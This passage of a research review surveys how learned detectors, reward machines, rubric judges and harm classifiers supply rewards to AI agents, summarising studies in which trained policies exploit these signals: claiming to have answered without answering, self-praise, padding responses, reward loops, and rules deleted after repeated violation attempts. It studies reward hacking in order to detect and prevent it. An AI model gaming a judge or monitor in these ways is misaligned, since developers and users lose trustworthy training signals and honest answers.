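Huang and colleagues treat the instruction rewards as an estimate h(s) of how much reward is still to come from state s. They use an earlier result that splits the agent's shortfall from optimal performance into two parts, one of which depends on how good h is. That part is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

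where π* is the optimal policy, π the agent's own, and V* and Ṽ* the best achievable values without and with the added rewards. The parameter β runs from 0 to 1, and lower values make the agent rely more on h.

Missing rewards make h too low, which increases the first sum. That sum covers the states the optimal policy visits, which don't change as the agent learns. False rewards make h too high, which can increase the second sum. That sum covers the states the agent itself visits, and the agent tends to visit states where h is too high, so the error can grow during training. This argument is about an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that false rewards always slow learning more than missing rewards do. But it is consistent with the simulated results and with Egashira and colleagues' finding that false accepts did more damage than false rejects.

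However, the comparison depends on what else rewards the agent. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent with only the exploration bonus receives no instruction rewards and still always reaches the exit. Without the bonus, every agent with no instruction rewards failed, while exact instruction rewards raised the success rate to 100 percent. Missing rewards are relatively harmless only if some other signal keeps the agent learning. An agent rewarded only through learned propositions has no other signal, so a detector that misses every success would leave it with nothing to learn from.

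Their proposed remedy pays at most once per instruction, and pays less if the detector reports that instruction often:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf 1[\text{score}\ge\hat q]-p,\;0\big)$$

The threshold q̂ lets through about 90 percent of correct examples, and p is the share of steps in the agent's recent episodes at which the detector marked the instruction complete. Because p is measured on the current agent, a false positive loses value as the agent learns to trigger it more often. Unfortunately, a real success that the task requires many times, such as drinking water in Crafter, also loses value.

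With one of the two detectors, this raised the score in a grid-world navigation task from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding an exploration bonus raised it further to 57.7, slightly above the 55.5 achieved with the bonus alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the combination scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, every version scored below the 16.8 that agents achieved without instruction rewards.

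*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems with a robot arm. In ten tasks, agents trained only on image-text similarity never succeeded. One agent moved its gripper to where it would be after opening a door, but never touched the handle. Agents trained only on the true reward averaged 37 percent success, and adding the unadjusted similarity score lowered this to 28 percent. FuRL reached 76 percent by using real successes and failures to correct the similarity score, and by alternating with a second agent trained only on the true reward. Both changes depend on true outcomes, which an agent trained only on learned propositions would not have.

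Both papers used image-text models published between 2021 and 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current vision-language models. But some false rewards attract an agent more than missing rewards repel it, for a reason that doesn't depend on the model.

### Propositions written as code

Many systems avoid learned detectors where the simulator already records whether each proposition is true. A language model can then write the specification, and sometimes also the code that checks its propositions. Li and colleagues tested how well models write specifications by asking two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, to turn English task descriptions into reward machines. On each of the four GeoGrid tasks, o3 was right in all five attempts. GPT-4o was right every time on three of the tasks, but on the fourth, Logic, all five of its machines contained one wrong transition that changed the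 reward.

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) have a language model write both the machine and a short Python function for each proposition. These functions read the simulator's state, so "has key" is true when the agent is carrying an object of type "key". Such code has no statistical error rate, but it can still check the wrong thing. In one task, the function for "entered the goal room" only tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which is correct only if the goal room is there. A comment in the code labels this an example check.

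Human reviewers corrected several of the machines. In one, the language model had omitted the possibility that the agent might drop a key after picking it up. In robot tasks, the original machines rewarded appropriate events but in the wrong amounts. This led the arm to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled the rewards.

Creus Castanver and colleagues also give conditions under which the additional rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. One is that these rewards must not add up to a positive total over any loop through the machine's states. In a task with a locked door, the agent gets 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.2 for losing it, so repeatedly dropping and retrieving it adds up to zero before discounting. This condition would also help with learned detectors, because the sum depends only on the machine's transitions. A detector that kept switching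 between "has key" and "no key" could not generate unlimited reward, although a false report at the last step would still trigger the final reward.

They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the one they publish for the robot tasks does not. The agent receives 0.2 for approaching the object and another 0.4 for grasping it. If it lets go, it loses 0.4 and the machine returns to its initial state, where the agent receives 0.2 again for being near the object. Each cycle of grasping and releasing therefore earns a net 0.2, even if the object stays in place and every label is correct. In most of these tasks, agents trained with the machine's rewards still succeeded more often than agents trained with only the true reward, so the loop did not dominate training there.

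For one task with two locked doors, Creus Castanver and colleagues plotted the machine's reward alongside the true success rate. Agents first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and then their success rate rose sharply. This is the right comparison, but the agents also received the true reward, which corrects some mistakes in the machine. For 1,000 other tasks, a second language model judged whether the generated machines and code were correct, and it judged those from larger models correct more often.

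The framework would also accept a query to another model instead of a Python function, but the experiments used only code. The paper's only learned visual reward was a comparison method that used CLIP, an image-text model from 2021, to score how well the screen matched a description of the goal. It made no progress on any task tested.

### Rules that block actions

In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) use temporal logic without training a policy. A language model chooses actions, and a program blocks any that violate the current rules. A second language model studies past attempts and writes new rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, do not take that action next". In 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47 to 72 percent. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the second model worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds.

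The simulator supplied the propositions for the household tasks, and the researchers wrote those for a Minecraft task by hand. The experiments therefore measure real task completion, but they cannot show what happens when an agent learns to satisfy a faulty detector. The most common failures in the household tasks came from propositions that could not easily express the goal. There are 24 ways to put four plates into four boxes, one in each, and a formula that treats every plate as a separate object has to allow for all of them.

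LogicGuard also deletes a rule once the agent has tried to break it more than a fixed number of times. This is sensible for a rule about efficiency, because repeated attempts may mean the rule is blocking the only way forward. If a developer applied the same policy to G(not harm), an agent could remove the prohibition by repeatedly trying to violate it, even with a perfect harm detector.

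## Language-model judges that score yes-or-no criteria

Much of the evidence on propositions that no program can check, such as "the agent deceived the customer", comes from rubric-based reinforcement learning. In this method, a language model reads a response and marks each item on a checklist, the rubric, as met or not met, and these marks determine the reward. Developers use it for tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice or explaining research.

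### A rubric as a one-step specification

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns ĝ_k = 1 if it thinks criterion k holds and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,\hat g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-\hat g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

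Each criterion is an atomic proposition, the judge is its detector, and the sign of the weight gives its polarity. The rubric acts as a reward machine that reads one label, pays R̂ and stops. If g*_k is the true value of criterion k and R* the reward computed from the true values, then

$$\hat R-R^*=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(\hat g_k-g^*_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

As in a temporal formula, the policy gains from false positives on positive criteria and from false negatives on negative ones.

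But a rubric has no order or memory. The judge grades each response separately, though it may see the earlier conversation as context. Studies of rubrics can therefore show how training changes a detector's errors at a single step, but not how those errors add up under "always" or "until".

A rubric also has no rejecting state. Suppose the shop gives 10 points for resolving the complaint, 5 for stating how long a refund takes, 5 for politeness and −10 for deception. A deceptive reply that meets the other three criteria scores 20/30. An honest, polite reply that states the refund time but doesn't resolve the complaint gets the same score. The shop's reward machine would end the episode after the deceptive reply and give no reward.

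*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) criticizes weighted sums because a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It instead groups criteria that must all hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles critical violations separately when it combines the scores. Both methods make rubrics more like logical specifications.

Rewards from a rubric can go wrong in two ways. The judge may score a criterion incorrectly, for example by marking "explains the refund policy" as met when the reply only states that the policy has been explained. This is a detector error. The judge may also score a criterion correctly when the criterion itself is inadequate, as when the reply pastes in the whole policy and the customer still can't find the answer. The perceived and actual returns then agree, and the fault is in the specification.

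### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

*Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and found that different judges led to different trained policies.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such differences develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each subject, they did one run with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and another with rewards from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three larger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but never supplied rewards.

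Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then computed the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,Z_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

N_k is 1 if criterion k is newly credited, and Z_k is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. The sums cover all criteria on 300 test prompts.

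| Training judge and subject | False positives before training, as a share of all criteria | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two percentage columns have different denominators, so the jump from 10 to 39 percent is not by itself a sign of exploitation. Some verdicts change between checks by chance, and these changes are wrong more often than verdicts in general. The share can rise without new exploitation if real improvement stalls and chance changes make up more of the new credits. But the weak judge's rewards kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, so chance changes cannot be the whole explanation.

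Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians and graded here by a different model, GPT-4.1, support this. With the weak judge used in training, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no safer, as the share of rejected credits in the medical task again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. However, each configuration was trained only once.

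Mahmoud and colleagues had one language model explain all 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit and another sort the explanations. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge inferred something the response never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

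The first group matters most for formal specifications. If each requirement were its own proposition, a program could apply the "and", so the judge could no longer overlook it, though the judge could still misjudge individual requirements. The proportions of the groups barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Training mostly produced more of the mistakes that the judges already made.

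The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and compared how likely it found those responses with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ln\pi(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})-\ln\pi(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]\text{ per token}$$

A Δ closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write if given the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With the weak judge, developers would have known to stop early only by tracking Δ.

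### Proxy scores and gold scores

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked scores from a training judge and a gold judge throughout training, using test prompts from different datasets. They were testing a remedy that leaves out random criteria at each step, but their baseline runs used ordinary rubrics. In these runs, they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs twenty times as much and graded responses only every 20 steps.

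On difficult medical prompts from HealthBench, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined to about 28 percent, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell further, from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues also tracked the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. Underclaim is the reverse. When all criteria count equally,

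$$\text{proxy-gold gap}=\text{overclaim}-\text{underclaim}$$

This matches the earlier formula for perceived and actual returns, with the gold judge in place of the truth. At step 600, the two judges' verdicts on criteria with positive weights were as follows.

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the proxy judge | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Accepted by the gold judge | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Overclaim | 41.5% | 43.4% |
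| Underclaim | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Overclaim as a share of criteria the gold judge rejected | 81% | 80% |

The last row is the false positive rate per proposition, as measured by the gold judge. It is about twice the overclaim fraction because the denominator of the overclaim fraction also includes criteria that the response met. When a response failed a criterion, the proxy judge usually gave credit anyway.

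With these error rates, a conjunction of criteria would protect better against poor responses than against a good response with one serious fault. The medical rubrics had about eight positive criteria each, and the gold judge rejected about half. If a specification required all eight and errors were independent, a response that failed four would still pass with probability 0.81⁴, or 43 percent. A response that failed only one would pass 81 percent of the time and receive the full reward.

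### Why a fixed bias cannot separate the curves

A lenient proxy judge is not enough to prove that training exploited anything. If true quality at step t is q(t), the two judges' scores might be q(t) + b and q(t) + c, where b and c are constant biases. The gap is then b − c at every step, so constant bias cannot make one score curve fall while the other rises.

The earlier formula for random errors gives the same result when every criterion has the same fixed error rates. If J (one minus the two error rates) is positive, the proxy score must fall when the true score falls. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the divergence, rather than the size of the gap, as evidence of hacking.

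Criteria with different error rates complicate this. Suppose the judge's verdicts follow the truth closely on one criterion (J = 0.9) and barely at all on another (J = 0.1). If a policy meets the first criterion 10 percentage points more often and the second 20 points less often, its average proxy score rises by 3.5 points and its true score falls by 5, although no error rate has changed. The policy has only stopped working on the second criterion, which the judge tends to credit anyway. Divergence is still evidence of optimization against the judge, but it doesn't prove that the policy found new blind spots.

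Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's own errors may instead have changed as the responses changed. They consider this less likely because the late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late response ran to the length limit.

### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody can observe how much of a judge's score comes from quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as

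$$\text{judge's score}=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon$$

where r_true is the true quality, B the judge's bias and ε random noise. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while the average of r_true stays level or falls.

They deliberately added a bias to the reward so that they could observe it. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric. The same model, acting as a second judge, checked for one surface feature, and the reward rose by 0.5 if the feature was present. The features were certain words, a blessing-like tone, a particular format, and praise of the response itself. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

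Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, possibly because these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. The researchers dated the onset of hacking by requiring both a gap between the biased and unbiased rewards and frequent use of the feature in top-scoring responses.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (step) | Onset estimated by the detection agent |
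|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Features with lower ratios generally took longer to spread. Similarly, rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers faded in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Six runs with four kinds of feature cannot establish the cause, but the trend held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

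The format bias also spread slowly after its onset. When the researchers directly asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format in only 66 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. A policy can therefore be less prone to exploit a judge's error when it has trouble producing the feature that triggers it. This difficulty would offer less protection against more capable policies.

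The planted biases damaged real performance. On HealthBench, training without the self-praise bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, the score was 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus and 23.7 after training with it.

For the last column of the table, a language-model agent searched the training logs for the onset of hacking. It could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late responses and wrote programs to test possible explanations for the changes. Its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps, with most of that error coming from the format run. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time detected no hacking in three of the six runs, which suggests that comparing responses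 over time is important. Since all six runs contained hacking, these results cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Credit for claiming to have answered

Self-praise can also earn rewards without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing small Qwen2.5 models for rubric-based reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In the standard method, the model first imitated complete answers from a larger teacher that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score.

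On science questions, the model increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without meeting them. When one task asked for a derivation in statistical physics, a response that described the derivation as complete, correct and clearly organized received full marks. A response from the other training method supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers searched 4,096 responses from step 600 for such claims and flagged 3,082. They had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims of correctness alone. A program then removed credit if the quoted text was missing or contained no real answer.

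| Grading | Mean score over all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Same judge with stricter instructions | 0.422 |
| After the program checked the quotations | 0.404 |

Unflagged responses kept their original scores, so the stricter instructions lowered the flagged ones by an average of 0.54. The problem was mostly the first fault, a judge misreading its criteria, and the judge could largely avoid it once someone had noticed and described the pattern. A detector's accuracy therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the underlying model.

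The regrading doesn't show how the stricter instructions would treat honest responses. In the other method, the student learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the student's own drafts before reinforcement learning. Only 1.7 percent of its responses were flagged at step 600, so the small drop in its score, from 0.894 to 0.889, is little evidence of whether the stricter judge is fair.

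Removing the instruction to maximize the score did not solve the problem. In a separate run, the standard method learned to outline what an answer should discuss without discussing it. Stricter grading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Undeserved full marks also remove the training signal for improvement. At step 600 of the first run, all eight sampled responses received full rubric credit on 41 percent of prompts. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so on those prompts the rubric did not favor an actual derivation over a claim of having written one.

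### Criteria that hold as written and still miss the purpose

A better judge cannot correct the second fault. For their medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

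On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their average length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The researchers suggest that the rubrics encouraged these changes, since criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 percent of the weight and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

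In the comparison without rubrics, however, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several mistakes. Part of the reversal may reflect this different definition of quality. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to errors and unwanted content, the overall decline was only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

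The imbalance also limits what we can learn about harm and deception from the rubric studies. They mostly concern false positives in which the judge marks required content as present when it is missing, an error that resembles a false "resolved". They provide much less evidence about false negatives in which the judge misses prohibited content, which is the error that benefits an agent under G(not deceive).

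A criterion can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by eleven language models for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. An honest response had to say that the documents could not answer the question. For each question, a certificate listed which claims the evidence allowed and which it did not.

One question asked for an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, so they supported no number. But one criterion in a generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave a response with this figure a score of 100, while the honest response scored 36.

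Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest response scored at least as high as the honest one. An attacking model saw the rubric and was told to maximize its score regardless of honesty. It exploited 8 to 26 percent of rubrics on 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, and 36 to 98 percent on 45 questions selected for difficulty. Asking the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, but at least 22 percent of their rubrics for the difficult questions were still exploited.

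Rubrics taken directly from the certificates had no failures in 45 cases. This shows that better criteria were possible, but it is not independent proof of their quality, because the same certificates determined what counted as dishonest.

These rates measure what a determined attacker can find, which may differ from what training finds. In a small test with no attacker, a model that could not see the rubric wrote five responses to each of 18 questions. The highest-scoring response contained a violation on 28 percent of questions, compared with 44 percent for a randomly chosen response. Whenever at least one of the five responses was honest, the highest-scoring one was honest. Flawed criteria can therefore be useful under weak selection, as other proxies often are. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such flaws before training begins.

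### Limits of a gold judge

Qin and colleagues also found that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the evaluator. They kept 45 rubrics, the attacker's responses and the scores fixed, and changed only the model that checked responses against the certificates. The exploitation rate was 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 5, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged all 15 cases that Opus flagged, but the experiment doesn't show which model was correct about the rest.

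Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally and has a maximum of 100. Individual panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous rejections scored about 80. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, also scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

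The results for the weak judge are therefore better supported than those for the strong one. HealthBench results independently confirmed the decline under GPT-4o-mini. But when GPT-OSS-120B credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, these expert comparisons give little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the 15 to 28 percent of credits that the panel rejected could be the panel's errors. The experts also graded responses from older GPT-4 models, so the test does not show how accurate the panel is on responses from models trained against a judge.

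Mistakes that both judges make are harder to find. Suppose the proxy judge wrongly accepts 40 percent of criteria and the gold judge repeats a quarter of those errors. The measured overclaim fraction is then 30 percent. If training shifts the policy towards the shared errors, the measured fraction can fall while the true fraction rises. This is a realistic concern because Mahmoud and colleagues found a nearly identical mix of errors in a weak and a strong judge.

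Choosing among many runs by their gold scores would also favour the policy that best suits the gold judge. Any monitor used to choose which model to keep would have the same effect.

Sometimes an actual outcome can replace the gold judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on agents with the true reward from the agents' environment, so a failed task that the judge passes is a known error. The shop's payment log could replace the gold judge for refunds, but not for deception.

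## Harm classifiers inside the training signal

The rubric studies contain little evidence about missed harm, the error that benefits an agent under G(not harm). Studies of training against harm classifiers contain more evidence about it, and they also cover false alarms, which can teach an agent to refuse harmless requests.

### A penalty, a limit or a rule

Let R be the reward for the task itself, such as resolving a complaint. Let Ĉ be 1 if the classifier flags any step of the conversation and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to use the classifier is a penalty of fixed size ν:

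$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R-\nu\hat C\big]$$

This lets the agent trade harm for task reward. The agent should take a harmful shortcut if it raises the task reward by more than ν times the shortcut's chance of detection.

A constraint limits how often the classifier may report harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form, with a threshold d and a multiplier λ:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C]\le d,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C]-d\big)$$

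The multiplier works as an adjustable penalty. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

In a rule, "harm" is a proposition, and the agent keeps its reward only if G(not harm) holds according to the classifier:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R\,(1-\hat C)\big]$$

The shop's reward machine does this. The constraint comes close to the same formula when d is 0, because E[Ĉ] is the probability that the classifier reports a violation of G(not harm). A limit of 0.03 allows three reported violations per hundred conversations, while a fixed penalty allows any number as long as the reward gained from them exceeds the penalties.

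All three objectives depend on the classifier's errors. Suppose it catches a share s of harmful conversations and wrongly flags a smaller share f of harmless ones. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the constraint requires sp + f(1 − p) ≤ d, or

$$p\le\frac{d-f}{s-f}$$

With d = 3 percent and f = 1 percent, a classifier that catches 95 percent of harm holds actual harm to 2.1 percent. If training moves the policy towards harms that the classifier catches only 10 percent of the time, the same limit permits 22 percent. If f exceeds d, even an agent that never harms anyone breaks the limit. The multiplier then keeps rising until the agent avoids whatever triggers the false alarms, which it can easily do by refusing to answer.

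### A learned cost and an adjustable multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constraint to Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. One model learned to predict helpfulness, and its prediction served as the reward. Another learned to predict a cost C, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

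The researchers first wrote the requirement as C ≤ 0 for every response, which closely matches G(not harm). Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they required it only on average:

$$J_C=\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

Constraining the average cost lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. With d = 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. When a learned model supplies the costs, such guarantees apply only to the model's scores, not to the harm itself.

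*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a similar method for models that also take images, writes out the multiplier's update:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here α is a step size, and the estimate of J_C is a moving average of the cost model's output. Harm that the cost model misclassifies as safe behaviour therefore lowers λ, which also weakens the penalty on the harms the model detects.

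Crowdworkers judged 2.45 percent of the model's responses to the test prompts harmful after three rounds of training, down from 53.08 percent for the original model. Helpfulness also improved. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very small and very large penalties sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

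For these results, the researchers collected labels on the current policy's responses in each round and trained a new cost model. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from unsafe responses was 95.6 percent in the first round, then 84.5 and 85.9 percent in the next two. The prompts had also become harder, because people had begun searching for ones that still produced harm, so the drop doesn't show the effect of training alone. A cost model left unchanged for all three rounds might have protected much less.

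### Propositions about a single reply

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses the word "proposition" in much the same sense as work on reward machines. Its propositions are 21 yes-or-no statements about a chatbot's reply, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses inability to comply" and "contains disallowed content". The probabilities that a grader model assigns to "yes" and "no" are used to estimate whether each statement is true.

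The rules depend on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief apology and a refusal that doesn't judge the user, while a harmless request calls for an answer. Refusing is therefore desirable on some prompts and undesirable on others. A program sorts the training prompts by kind, and when it classified a prompt as needing a firm refusal, its classification differed from the human label 10 percent of the time. On some of those prompts, the rules may have rewarded the wrong behaviour even when the grader judged the response correctly.

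The rules sort replies into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The method multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions to get a probability for each class, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where R_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φ_i are the proposition and class probabilities, and the w_i are weights. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies of known quality to each prompt. Whenever reply a should rank above reply b, the fitting procedure minimizes

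$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(b)-R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

which is zero only if a leads by at least 1. With at most 23 features, this takes a few minutes on a laptop. As with a rubric's weighted sum, a very high helpfulness score could in principle outweigh disallowed content.

The policy then trains on R_tot. Members of the research team compared three large models without knowing which was which.

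| Safety training | Replies free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Reward model trained on human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

If the policy had learned to exploit the grader, the grader should have rated its replies safe more often than other evaluators did, but the difference was small. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the grader's propositions counted 96.0 percent of replies as safe, and Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, counted 95.2 percent. However, training used each safety prompt only once, so optimization pressure was modest, and only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation called for a firm refusal.

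### Learned and true labels in text games

Researchers can measure the effects of classifier errors in text adventure games because they can label every situation in advance. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), annotators read more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 games and marked harmful actions with a severity from 1 to 3. The games often reward harm, and 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral.

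The researchers steered their agents with a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. In one version, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action. In another, they subtracted 10 from the action's estimated value, which effectively banned it. They repeated both versions with the true annotations in place of the model's judgments. The table gives the total severity of harm to others per episode.

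| Method | Learned classifier | True annotations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Ban on flagged actions | 1.90 | 0.13 |

Banning actions that the learned classifier flagged reduced harm by 39 percent, while a ban based on true labels reduced it by 96 percent. (Hendrycks and colleagues write 64 percent for the learned ban, but their table gives 39.) With the penalty, the learned classifier produced about half the reduction that true labels did. All these agents scored less than 4 percent of the available points, so the comparison covers only a small part of each game.

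The classifier's weakness could explain the gap without any exploitation. It received only the text of the action, without the situation or its consequences, and was fairly poor at recognizing harm from that. Agents with the learned ban also caused less harm than unsteered agents throughout training, so any adaptation to the classifier's mistakes did not cancel its benefit. Even the true labels are debatable, since crowdworkers in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) considered only 81 percent of the annotated situations morally significant in context.

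Pan and colleagues extended this approach in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other violations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ten of the games to compare learned classifiers with the true labels. Its results are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Violation | Agent trained for points | Steered by a learned classifier | Steered by true labels |
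|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 50 | 30 |
| Deception | 142 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 71 | 43 |
| Unfair treatment | 172 | 90 | 23 |

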